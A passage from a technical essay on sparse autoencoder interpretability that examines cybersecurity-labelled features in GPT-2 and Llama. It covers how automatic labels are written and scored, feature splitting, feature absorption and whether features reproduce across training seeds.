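A fair test would compare several texts of each kind, since one sentence could be an exception. Testing the second half of the hypothesis requires an intervention. For example, a researcher could run GPT-2 on "The company's files were stolen by", check that the feature fires there, and then set it to zero. If the probability of "hackers" doesn't fall, in this text or others like it, the feature probably doesn't promote the word.

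### Completing words that begin with "cyber"

Feature 2760 comes from the 6,144-feature dictionary in the same release, also for layer 8. Neuronpedia labels it "keywords related to cybercrime and cybersecurity" and gives its density as 0.238%, or about 7,500 firings in the sample. The tokens it raises most are netic, at 1.61, and punk, at 1.27. The rest of its top ten are crime, security, prus, bull, crim, attacks, net and criminal, with weights from 1.15 down to 1.00.

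None of these tokens begins with a space. Only about a third of GPT-2's vocabulary lacks a leading space, so ten tokens drawn at random would all lack one about once in 47,000 tries. Most of them form a word, or the start of one, when "cyber" comes first: cybernetic, cyberpunk, cybercrime, cybersecurity, cyberbullying, cyberattacks. The exception, prus, completes "Cyprus". Raising prus makes sense for a feature that completes words beginning with "Cy", but not for one about computer crime.

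Feature 2760 therefore probably fires on the beginning of a word, usually "cyber", and raises the logits of tokens that could finish it. The label describes the texts where the feature fires most strongly, but not this word-completion role. Neuron alignment is slightly more informative than it was for feature 106, because only about 2% of random directions would have a largest coordinate that rounds to 0.15 or more, as this one does. But the three largest coordinates make up only 6% of the direction's squared length, and the page doesn't show what those dimensions do.

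The completion hypothesis would be supported if the feature fired as strongly on "cyber" in "cyberpunk" as in "cybersecurity". It would be wrong if the feature fired mainly on "security", after the word is complete, or equally strongly throughout an article on computer fraud that never uses "cyber".

#### The same completions at layer 1

Feature 8790 also raises the logits of netic and punk, but it reads the residual stream just before layer 1, when only one layer has written to it. The other tokens it raises most, as listed on Neuronpedia, are ␣cyber, ␣espionage, ␣hackers, ␣hacker, ␣Cyber, ␣aggress, ategory and ␣hacking.

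The important difference is in how the features affect ␣cyber. Feature 8790 gives it a weight of 1.06, while it isn't among feature 2760's top ten tokens. "Cyber" rarely follows "cyber", so raising it would be a poor way to complete the word. But GPT-2's tied embeddings could produce this weight as a side effect if feature 8790 represents the word "cyber". Feature 8790 therefore looks more like a detector for that word, with some likely completions and associations attached, while feature 2760 looks more like a predictor.

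The two features probably still write in related directions. They share two of their ten most raised tokens and three of their ten most lowered (ered, ␣LINE and ␣Vie), whereas chance would produce almost no overlap. The SAE weights are public, so anyone could check this by calculating the cosine similarity between the two decoder directions.

Feature 8790 also complicates the completion hypothesis. At a density of 0.007%, it fires only about 220 times in a sample of the same size. If it fires on nearly every "cyber", that word beginning can account for only about 3% of feature 2760's firings. The rest could be on other word beginnings or weak responses to related text. Alternatively, feature 8790 might miss many uses of "cyber". Without feature 2760's example texts, the completion hypothesis is a claim only about that feature's strongest firings, as with feature 106.

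### Hostile acts and words spelled like "hack"

Feature 6898, at layer 8, has two automatic labels on Neuronpedia: "terms related to cybersecurity and threat detection" and "concepts related to cybersecurity threats and measures". The ten tokens it raises most, with weights from 1.07 down to 0.95, are ␣exploiting, ␣aggress, ␣infiltr, ␣harassing, ␣stalking, ␣invading, ␣opportun, ␣exploit, ␣threaten and ␣attacks. All ten begin a new word. "Exploit" and "infiltrate" would fit a security article, but "stalking" and "invading" suggest hostile acts in general.

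Feature 6898 may fire on threats of all kinds, with the labelling model happening to see examples about computers, or it may fire mainly on cybersecurity text and raise the logits of a broader vocabulary. The density of 1.000% favours the first explanation, because hostile acts in general are more common in web text than computer attacks. Testing the feature on a newspaper report about an invading army could help decide between the two. If it fires strongly, the labels are too narrow.

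Feature 3441, at layer 5, fires on about one token in 4,300. Neuronpedia labels it "words related to cyber activities like hacking" and "terms related to hacking and cybersecurity activities", but none of the ten tokens whose logits it raises most is a security word. They are intosh, acked, ACK, heimer, luster, enzie, berry, ademic, acks and romising, with weights from 0.91 down to 0.66.

Most of the tokens on the list fit the spelling of "hack". The tokens acked, ACK and acks are the ends of "hacked", "HACK" and "hacks". Four more tokens finish words whose first part ends in "ack": Hackintosh, lackluster, Mackenzie and blackberry. "Academic" is a looser match, and heimer and romising don't fit.

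Feature 3441 may fire on "hack" and write a direction that partly reflects the word's spelling. It can't fire on every word that ends in "ack", because it fires on one token in 4,300 and "back" alone is more common than that. The spelling pattern is easy to find after reading the token list, so it needs a separate test. A researcher could collect all the tokens that complete words whose first syllable ends in "ack" and check whether they rank higher for this feature than other word endings.

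Counting the tokens in each top ten that begin with a space, and so usually begin a new word, separates the five features fairly well:

| Feature | Layer | Density | Label (shortened) | Top-ten tokens with an initial space | Most likely job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | 8 | 0.900% | hacking and cybersecurity | 5 | Raises computer security vocabulary |
| 2760 | 8 | 0.238% | cybercrime and cybersecurity | 0 | Completes words beginning "cyber" or "Cy" |
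| 8790 | 1 | 0.007% | terms related to cybersecurity | 7 | Detects the word "cyber" |
| 6898 | 8 | 1.000% | cybersecurity and threat detection | 10 | Raises words for hostile acts |
| 3441 | 5 | 0.023% | cyber activities like hacking | 0 | Responds to "hack", including its spelling |

The last column is less certain for feature 3441 than for the other features. A reader who searched Neuronpedia for "cybersecurity" and saw only the labels could not tell that the features differ.

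### How a language model writes a label

The GPT-3.5-Turbo labels for features 106, 2760 and 8790 all come from the same method. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* describes it as a modified version of the method in OpenAI's 2023 paper on explaining neurons with language models. The software gives the labelling model a list of tokens, each with its activation, and asks for a short explanation.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) recreated Neuronpedia's procedure using the five passages on which each feature fires most strongly. If feature 106 was labelled this way, its label is based on only five passages, although the feature fired about 28,300 times.

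The label also depends on which model writes it. For one feature in Google's Gemma-2B, GPT-4o-mini wrote "statements or discussions related to economic agreements or negotiations", while GPT-4o wrote "names of places or locations". Labels from people and models can also differ in breadth. For a neuron in layer 6 of GPT-2 small, a Neuronpedia user wrote about "cyberattackers", whereas GPT-4-turbo wrote "phrases related to malicious actions or threats".

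A July 2024 post by EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, gives an example of labels that are too broad or too narrow. For a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word stop" is too broad because it includes many uses where the feature doesn't fire, while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't".

Labels based on the strongest examples tend to be too narrow. Labels scored better when the researchers gave the labelling model examples from across the activation range rather than only the strongest ones. This would explain feature 6898's label if its strongest examples were about computers and its weaker ones about stalking or war.

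#### Labels that miss the function

A label can also describe the texts a feature fires on without describing what the feature does in them. Neuronpedia labels another feature "words related to cybersecurity and hacking", but the tokens the feature raises most are ␣Association, ␣Prevention, ␣Index, ␣Disorder, ␣Removal, ␣Strategies and ␣Syndrome, which look like the last words of capitalised names. The feature may fire partway through a name such as "Intrusion Prevention" or "Malware Removal" and help predict its last word, but "Disorder" and "Syndrome" suggest that the names don't have to be about security.

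Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, says that most automatic labelling methods don't show the labelling model the top positive logits. The newer method he describes shows them, along with the tokens that come straight after the strongest activation in each example. For one feature in Gemma-2-2B, the old method gave a mixture of locations, political words and code, while the new one gave "cities". For another feature, the old label was "citation numbers" and the new one was "say 8", because an 8 followed the strongest activation in every example.

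The "say 8" label is weaker evidence of what the feature does than it looks. Lin notes that the feature's top logits are unrelated to 8, so it doesn't promote that token through the direct path. It might do so through later layers, or it might only fire where an 8 comes next. Setting the feature to zero would help distinguish these two possibilities.

Agreement between feature 106's label and its logits counts as evidence because the label was based only on activations. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* also shows the labelling model the top ten logits, so a label of that type would probably agree with the logits even if the feature fired on something else.

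### How researchers score labels

EleutherAI treats a label as a classifier that predicts which texts activate the feature. *Recall* is the share of activating texts that fit the label, and *precision* is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature. Suppose feature 6898 activates on 100 passages, 40 about computer attacks and 60 about other hostile acts. If it activates on every passage about computer attacks, the label "cybersecurity threats" has 100% precision but 40% recall.

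Researchers use several tests:

| Test | What the scoring model does |
|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on every token, for comparison with the real activations |
| Detection | Reads whole passages and picks those that should activate the feature |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether highlighted tokens in a passage are the ones that activate it |
| Generation | Writes new passages that should activate the feature |

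For its detection test, EleutherAI used 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random passages that didn't activate the feature. Random passages are a weak test of precision. If 3% of web passages are about crime, 20 of them contain 0.6 crime passages on average. So the label "crime" would score almost as well as a narrower label, even if the feature responded only to computer crime.

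Generation exposed more errors. The researchers asked a model to write ten activating examples for each of 300 labels, and for a significant fraction of the labels, none of the examples activated the feature. They suggest that these labels may leave out necessary context, although the failures could also come from the model that wrote the examples. In fuzzing, by contrast, the scoring model failed to recognise passages with the wrong tokens highlighted.

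A label can pass detection and still fit many other features equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that human experts had labelled in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, a small open-source model. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features across 18 layers.

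This percentage isn't an estimate for a typical dictionary, because the experts had labelled many features from the same areas of grammar. But McCann counted only identical labels, which would miss the five cybersecurity features, whose labels differ slightly in wording. The count could be too low for dictionaries where many labels paraphrase each other.

McCann proposes a *discrimination score* for feature labels. For each feature, the test pairs passages that activate it with passages that activate only a neighbour, meaning another feature that fires on similar texts. A judge uses the label to decide which passage in each pair activates the original feature. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 50%, the same as guessing. McCann didn't run the test, so we don't yet know how well labels would score.

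Scoring features one at a time can also hide *feature absorption*, in which a feature appears to track a concept but doesn't fire on some examples because another feature fires instead. *DECODE* (2026) points out that such features look fine in isolation. If a feature for hacking didn't fire on "hacked" because a separate feature did, its strongest examples wouldn't reveal the gap.

### Describing features by what they do to the output

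Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels based on activating texts with two kinds based on the feature's effect on output. *Vocabulary projection* gives the labelling model the 50 tokens the feature raises most and the 50 it lowers most, according to the logit lens. *Token change* amplifies the feature while the model processes 32 random passages, then lists the tokens whose logits changed most. They also combined all three kinds of evidence, either by asking the labelling model for one description or by joining three separate ones.

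For their input test, they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. A description passed if the feature's highest activation in each sentence was greater, on average, in the first group than in the second. It failed if no sentence activated the feature, since both averages were then zero.

In the output test, the researchers steered the model by fixing the feature's activation at four different values. At each value, the model continued three short openings, such as "I think", which produced 12 texts. They did the same for two random features. GPT-4o mini then had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, where a random guess would be right one time in three.

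The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed for SAE features in the residual stream. The margins of error are about two points.

| Evidence for the description | Gemma-2 2B, input | Gemma-2 2B, output | GPT-2 small, input | GPT-2 small, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.6 | 49.2 | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 | 56.5 | 23.7 | 42.8 |
| Token change | 44.7 | 54.9 | 25.4 | 43.4 |
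| All three, one description | 66.6 | 64.9 | 60.4 | 47.2 |
| All three, joined descriptions | 57.7 | 66.9 | 42.4 | 46.9 |

In Gemma-2, labels from activating texts did better on the input test, while labels based on the feature's output effects did better on the output test. In GPT-2 small, however, labels from activating texts did much better on the input test and about as well as the others on the output test. The researchers suggest that GPT-2's results may be noisier because it is a small and less capable model. For a GPT-2 feature such as 106, these results don't show that replacing the usual label with one based on logits would help.

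The input test is also lenient. The prompt asked for unrelated sentences as negatives, so "computers" would probably pass as a description of feature 106. A pass shows that a description has roughly the right topic, but not that it has the right scope.

#### How often input and output differ

The researchers also compared by hand the input and output descriptions of 100 Gemma-2 features that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input description. The remaining 13% had no clear connection. One feature fired on competitive business text and promoted the idea of war, which together suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

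Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, tested the boundaries of labels more strictly. An AI agent wrote separate descriptions of a feature's input, its output and the relation between them, then revised them after testing. To score an input description, the researchers used the share *A* of fitting texts that activated the feature and the share *B* of near misses that didn't:

$$S=\frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

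A label that is much too broad does badly on this score. If *A* is 95% and *B* is 20%, the score is 33%. The agent's descriptions averaged 91.4% on 100 Gemma-2 features, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent that described only the input side.

Of 250 features, 215 had input and output descriptions that both passed. The two descriptions had the same meaning for only 29.3% of these features. For 63.7%, the meanings differed but were related, as with a feature that fired on tourism and promoted destinations such as Malibu. For the other 7.0%, the meanings had no established connection. One of these features fired on "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst".

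The boundary between related and unrelated meanings is imprecise, because a language model helped to draw it and can usually find some connection between two ideas. For example, one feature counted as related because it fired on "alone" and promoted words like "horrible". But both studies found that input and output had the same meaning in fewer than half of the features, despite using different methods and categories. Feature 106's label therefore matches its logits more closely than a reader should expect by default.

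### Choosing between input and output labels

The main argument for input labels is that many people want to know where a feature fires, for example to find text about hacking. An input label describes this directly, and researchers can test it on ordinary text without changing the model. Output descriptions also depend on the vocabulary, so they may not work for features that track properties such as position in a sentence.

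Some features are hard to interpret from their activating texts. EleutherAI describes one in Pythia that fires on function words and punctuation with no obvious pattern, while the tokens whose logits it raises most are "her", "she" and "herself". A label based on its inputs would be vague at best. Neuronpedia's label for feature 2760 is less vague, but it doesn't mention that the feature completes words, which is the most useful fact about it.

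People who want to change a model's behaviour have more reason to prefer output labels, because steering depends on what the feature promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that describing features from activating texts takes at least a hundred times as much computation as producing output labels. Output labels can also help to find inputs that activate a feature. The researchers took features in Gemma-2 that Neuronpedia listed as dead and built prompts from the tokens those features affected most. These prompts activated 62% of the dead residual-stream features.

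Steering holds a feature at an unusual activation on every token, often in texts where it would never fire, so the result may not match what the feature does in normal use. A feature's output list can also be unreadable if the reader doesn't know what the feature fires on. Feature 3441's list looks like random word endings, but most of it makes sense once the reader knows that the feature probably fires on "hack".

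Combined descriptions did best overall in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests, even on the input test, but EleutherAI found no significant improvement when it gave the labelling model extra information, including logits. The difference may come from the scoring. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer description gives the test model more chances to write a sentence that activates the feature, so part of the gain on the input test could come from length rather than accuracy.

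The simplest improvement to these five labels would be to state separately what the feature fires on and what it raises. Feature 2760's label could read "fires on 'cyber'; raises endings such as 'security' and 'punk'", and feature 6898's could read "fires on cybersecurity threats; raises words for hostile acts". The first half of each label would still need checking against examples where the feature fires more weakly, and the second half would need testing by intervening on the feature.

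## The cybersecurity concept in dictionaries of different sizes

An SAE with 3,072 features has room for only a few about computer security, while one with 49,152 could have separate features for hackers, phishing and data breaches. Researchers call it *feature splitting* when several narrow features in a larger dictionary replace a broad one in a smaller dictionary. Bloom's series for studying this, which includes feature 106's dictionary, has eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features. Bloom trained all eight with the same sparsity penalty, learning rate, random seed and 300 million tokens, according to the training logs in *Jbloom's workspace*, so only the size varies. Larger dictionaries reconstruct the activations better, with diminishing returns. Going from 768 to 3,072 features cuts the squared error by 32%, while going from 24,576 to 98,304 cuts it by 17%.

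### Ten security features

The table lists ten features whose labels on Neuronpedia mention hacking, cybersecurity or cyber attacks.

| Dictionary size | Feature | Label (shortened) | Density | Five most raised tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 556 | technology and cybersecurity | 4.493% | ␣servers, ␣encrypted, ␣VPN, ␣iCloud, ␣Gmail |
| 3,072 | 106 | hacking and cybersecurity | 0.900% | ␣hackers, ␣hacker, CVE, intosh, ware |
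| 3,072 | 2024 | physical or cyber attacks | 0.705% | ␣against, ␣attacks, iveness, ␣attack, attack |
| 6,144 | 2760 | cybercrime and cybersecurity | 0.238% | netic, punk, crime, security, prus |
| 12,288 | 214 | cyber security and digital attacks | 0.451% | ␣them, ␣him, ␣unsuspecting, ␣Them, ␣the |
| 24,576 | 2260 | cyber attacks, hacking and data breaches | 0.361% | ␣unlawfully, ␣indiscrim, ␣unnecessarily, ␣altogether, ␣offline |
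| 24,576 | 6533 | hacking and illegal behavior | 0.101% | arthed, Loop, Depth, ocity, ition |
| 24,576 | 8452 | cybersecurity attacks and different kinds of crimes | 0.053% | haven, hemy, headed, feeding, eworthy |
| 49,152 | 26670 | cyber security breaches and hacks | 0.069% | ␣by, ␣BY, ␣merciless, ␣electronically, ␣accidentally |
| 49,152 | 46167 | cyber threats and attacks | 0.006% | DoS, ␣mitigation, threat, ␣swarm, ␣attack |

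These pages are a selection found by searching for security terms. The six dictionaries have 96,768 features in total, and the search misses any whose label uses other words.

Density falls unevenly as the dictionaries grow. Feature 2760 fires less often than features 214 and 2260, which come from larger dictionaries, and the densities of the three features from the 24,576-feature dictionary differ by a factor of seven. The overall fall is weak evidence that the cybersecurity concept splits. If the number of features firing on each token stayed the same, average density would fall 16-fold between 3,072 and 49,152 features, whatever the features were about. The average density of the two listed features at each of those sizes falls 21-fold, which is not much more.

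The meanings narrow in some cases. Feature 556 raises the logits of everyday computing words, from passwords to WiFi, while feature 46167 appears to concern a single kind of attack. Its top token on Neuronpedia is DoS, which completes "DDoS", a distributed denial-of-service attack that floods a server with traffic. The tokens ␣mitigation and ␣amplification also fit, since amplification multiplies that traffic. The feature fires on only about 190 of the 3.1 million sampled tokens.

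Other features seem to be limited more by grammar than by subject. Feature 214 on Neuronpedia raises ␣them, ␣him, ␣us, ␣someone and ␣anybody, among other tokens, and these could all be the object of a verb such as "hack". Feature 26670 raises ␣by, ␣electronically and ␣perpetrated, so it may fire after a participle, as in "was hacked by". For features 6533 and 8452, also on Neuronpedia, I can't find a reading that connects the top tokens with the labels.

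The labels are a poor guide to whether features narrow as dictionaries grow. Feature 8452 has a broader label than feature 106, although it comes from a dictionary eight times the size. Differences in wording may also come from the labelling model, since Neuronpedia credits the labels in the 49,152-feature dictionary to GPT-4o-mini and the others to GPT-3.5-Turbo.

This doesn't show what happens to feature 106 in larger dictionaries, because none of the seven features from those dictionaries has ␣hacker or ␣hackers among its top ten tokens. The larger dictionaries probably do have a feature that raises these tokens, but the search didn't find it.

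### How to test whether two features are related

Splitting a feature can lower the training loss even when the extra features reveal nothing new about the model. Suppose texts about DDoS attacks have the activation **h** + *a***u** and texts about phishing have **h** + *a***v**, where **h** is a shared hacking direction and **h**, **u** and **v** are perpendicular unit vectors. If the two kinds of text are equally common, a single feature does best by pointing at their average, which leaves a squared error of *a*²/2 on every text. Two features can reconstruct both kinds perfectly, and only one fires on each text. The total activation rises slightly, but the split still lowers the loss if the sparsity penalty is small.

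Two pairs of features in the table could be related in this way. Features 2024 and 46167 both have ␣attack, ␣attacks and Attack among their ten most raised tokens. Features 2260 and 26670 share ␣unnecessarily and ␣offline. Features 214, 2260 and 26670 all have their largest coordinate on dimension 447, but that is weak evidence because 447 is an outlier dimension involved in attention.

One test of whether two features are related is the cosine similarity between their decoder directions. The best match among 49,152 random directions would be about 0.15, so related features should score well above that. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't show which feature is the general one. *Tree SAE* (2026) reports that pairs found by highest cosine similarity are not guaranteed to be parent and child.

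Co-firing is a better test of whether feature 26670 is a narrower version of feature 2260. A researcher runs both SAEs on the same text and counts the tokens on which both features fire. If feature 26670 is narrower, nearly all of its roughly 2,200 firings in the sample should be among feature 2260's 11,400. Those shared tokens could make up at most about 19% of feature 2260's firings. Two unrelated features with these densities would fire together on about eight tokens. Since both features probably respond to security text, a fairer comparison would use another security feature from the larger dictionary.

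Co-firing works less well for two features in the same dictionary because of absorption, in which a general feature stops firing exactly where a specific one fires.

### Feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied absorption using the first letter of a word, a property with a known answer for every word. They gave Google's Gemma-2-2B some worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and asked for the first letter of a new word. They recorded the residual stream at that word and trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to read the letter from it, using 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing.

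For each letter, they then looked for the SAE feature whose encoder direction was closest to the probe. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 features each. No SAE did as well as the probe. In the sparsest SAEs, the letter features were usually right when they fired but missed many words.

Feature 6510 at layer 3 was a typical case. It appeared to detect words beginning with S and had an F1 score of 0.81, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. But it didn't fire on "short", and feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fired instead. Feature 1085's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream.

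The researchers confirmed this by ablation. They measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. Setting feature 1085 to zero lowered this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other feature had an effect nowhere near 0.5. They then removed the S component from feature 1085's direction and repeated the ablation, and the large effect disappeared. The model was therefore using the S component of the "short" feature to name the letter.

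Feature 6510's example texts would not reveal this gap, since they include only words on which it fires. Finding the gap requires a separate list of texts on which the feature *should* fire, which is easy to make for first letters but much harder for hacking. If feature 106 failed to fire on a security notice, it could be because a more specific feature absorbed that case rather than because feature 106 has a narrower meaning.

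#### Why training favours it

Suppose a parent concept has direction **p** and a child concept has direction **c**, where the directions are perpendicular and of length one, and the child never occurs without the parent. On a text with both, the activation vector is **p** + **c**. An SAE can reconstruct this with two features, each with an activation of 1, or it can turn the parent feature off and give the child feature a decoder direction halfway between **p** and **c**. The table compares the total activation of the two solutions, which determines the sparsity penalty.

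| Solution | Text with the parent only | Text with both |
|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Full absorption | 1 | 0 + √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Both solutions reconstruct every text perfectly, but absorption has a lower penalty. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this in which the child's decoder direction can be longer than one. The reduction is then larger, with the total falling from 2 to 1, but the calculation above shows that absorption lowers the penalty even when every direction has length one.

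In another experiment, small SAEs were trained on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one feature for each. When one concept (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the parent feature stopped firing whenever the child was present. Absorption was partial if the parent's strength varied. On one input with both concepts, the parent feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00. In a real histogram, such cases would be among the weakest activations, even though the text is a good example of the parent concept.

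Absorption may make a feature's encoder and decoder point in different directions. In the example above, the parent feature's encoder has to respond to **p** but not to **p** + **c**, so it points along **p** − **c**, while its decoder still points along **p**. The cosine similarity between them is 0.71. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this difference to look for absorption, but a low cosine similarity is weak evidence on its own because the two directions can differ for other reasons.

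#### How common it is

The count of absorption cases in real models started with words that the probe classified correctly but the letter features missed. A word counted as absorbed if ablating one other feature had a much larger effect than ablating any of the rest, and that feature's direction had some similarity to the probe. The absorption rate was the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

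"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity. Absorption also occurred in TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. The paper's measure probably underestimates the rate, because it ignores partial absorption and absorption by several features together. It can't be used after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the first letter to the position where the model answers.

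Not every split causes this problem. In one SAE, one feature fired on lowercase words beginning with L and another on uppercase ones. Together they still cover the concept, and a reader could describe each one accurately. With absorption, a reader couldn't guess the exceptions from the feature's examples.

In Bloom's series, a general security feature may therefore have more gaps in a larger dictionary, which would lower its density without changing its apparent meaning. Feature 46167 could be an absorbing feature, since its direction raises the logits of "attack" as well as words specific to DDoS. It could equally raise "attack" because "DDoS attack" is a common phrase. To decide between these explanations, a researcher could look for a general attack feature in the same dictionary and, if there is one, check whether it fires on "DDoS".

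### Attempts to prevent absorption

The best-known remedy is the *Matryoshka SAE*. Its training objective requires the first few features to reconstruct the activations on their own, and requires the same of successively larger groups that include them, up to the full dictionary. If a general feature in the smallest group stopped firing on "short", that group would reconstruct "short" badly, because the specific feature for "short" is only in a larger group.

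*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested this on artificial data with known parent and child concepts. The Matryoshka SAE's parent features kept firing whichever child was present, and its learned directions closely matched the true ones. A standard SAE trained on the same data mixed parent concepts with child concepts.

The method also helps in real models. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports substantially less absorption and splitting on Gemma-2-2B than with other designs, with competitive reconstruction. But the nested objective takes more computation and doesn't guarantee that separate training runs learn the same features.

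*HiPACE* (2026) argues that the first feature in a Matryoshka dictionary will align with the parent concept, but the argument depends on an additional assumption about the data or the training. It also implies that, once the dictionary has a parent feature, the SAE will leave out a child's extra detail whenever the sparsity penalty for another active feature exceeds the improvement in reconstruction. A parent feature can therefore have no gaps even when features for some of its children are missing.

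*Tree SAE* identifies another limitation of earlier hierarchical designs, including Matryoshka SAEs. They learn general and specific features but don't record which specific feature belongs to which general one, so researchers have to match them afterwards.

### Whether another training run finds the same features

An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by a *seed*. If the model itself uses a feature, we might expect an SAE trained from another seed to find it too. In an encouraging early result, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed.

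Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on a middle layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They then paired features across the two SAEs one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

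Only 42% of the features were shared, and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Even across nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. The shared fraction fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training.

Shared features had higher-scoring labels on average, but some unmatched features also had labels that scored very well. One fired on "the" and similar words in formal legal text, and its label scored 0.91 out of 1, although its cosine similarity to the closest feature in the other SAE was only 0.27. A single SAE therefore misses some interpretable features that another run would find.

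#### The type of SAE matters

These results came mostly from TopK SAEs, whereas feature 106's SAE uses a ReLU with an L1 penalty. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared the two types in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7, close to where feature 106's SAE takes its input. Their main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs that each had 16,384 features and differed only in random seed. They called a feature *stable* if at least 95% of the other runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it, and *unstable* if at most 5% did.

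| Type of SAE | Features firing per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Feature 106 would therefore probably reappear if Bloom retrained its SAE with another seed, especially since Paulo and Belrose found better agreement in smaller dictionaries. Feature 46167 is less likely to reappear because its dictionary is 16 times as large. Bloom used the same seed throughout, so his series can't show whether either feature would reappear.

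In the TopK SAEs, unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues compensated for this difference by deleting four unstable features for every stable one, but deleting the unstable ones still had much less effect on reconstruction and next-word prediction. Labels for unstable features also mentioned substrings more than three times as often as labels for stable ones. After 10 billion tokens of training, about 8% of features were still unstable.

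Unstable features may still reflect something real. The individual directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. Different runs found the plane but represented it with different directions.

### What this means for "the model's own concept"

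A plausible label is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, automatic labels could still score highly. Most features in those SAEs did not reappear with another seed, so comparing seeds revealed a problem that the label scores did not.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that SAEs can do well on functional measures, such as reconstruction, even if their features aren't reproducible.

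A feature can appear with every training seed and still not be a unit the model itself uses. Absorption lowers the training loss whatever the seed, so every run could produce a feature for words beginning with S that leaves out "short". Dictionary size also changes the features, even with a fixed seed. Depending on its size, an SAE trained on GPT-2 may have one broad feature for computing or a separate one for DDoS attacks, although GPT-2 itself is unchanged.

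Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. I think GPT-2 probably represents information about hacking at this layer, but I'm much less sure that it groups that information the way feature 106 does.

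## Cybersecurity features at early and late layers

A feature's list of raised tokens depends on where its SAE sits in the model as well as on the dictionary size. The table compares five features whose Neuronpedia labels are about cybersecurity, three from Llama models and two from GPT-2 small.

| Feature | Model | Layers already run | Density | Four most raised tokens | Lowest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
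| 24620 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8 of 32 | 0.078% | Jur 0.08, áhnout 0.07, ␣ive 0.07, ␣Hitler 0.06 | −0.07 |
| 28186 | Llama 3.1 8B | 24 of 32 | 0.135% | ␣cyber 0.32, ␣hacking 0.28, ␣compromise 0.27, ␣hacks 0.26 | −0.16 |
| 22555 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26 of 32 | 0.061% | ␣cyber 0.38, ␣security 0.36, ␣cybersecurity 0.31, ␣Cyber 0.30 | −0.16 |
| 8808 | GPT-2 small | 1 of 12 | 0.008% | ␣cybersecurity 1.22, ␣security 0.89, ␣connectivity 0.82, ␣hacker 0.80 | −0.76 |
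| 14602 | GPT-2 small | 2 of 12 | 0.225% | ␣hackers 1.05, ␣malware 1.05, ␣passwords 1.04, CVE 1.01 | −0.77 |

### Three features in Llama models

Neuronpedia labels feature 24620 "Cybersecurity/hacking", but its top ten tokens look like noise and include an Arabic word, a Chinese fragment and ␣MAIN. The highest and lowest weights, 0.08 and −0.07, are also nearly symmetrical, as they would be for a random direction.

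The two later features are quite different. Nine of the ten tokens that Neuronpedia lists for feature 28186 are forms of "hack" or "cyber", and all ten listed for feature 22555 fit its label. For both features, the highest weight is at least twice as far from zero as the lowest. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so if the weights followed a bell curve, the highest and lowest would each be about 4.4 standard deviations from the average. If −0.16 were the lower end of such a curve, the weight for ␣cyber would be roughly nine standard deviations above zero for feature 28186 and ten for feature 22555.

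The weights themselves shouldn't be compared between pages, because the pages don't give the lengths of the decoder directions. Doubling the length of a feature's decoder direction doubles the feature's weights, even though the direction still points the same way.

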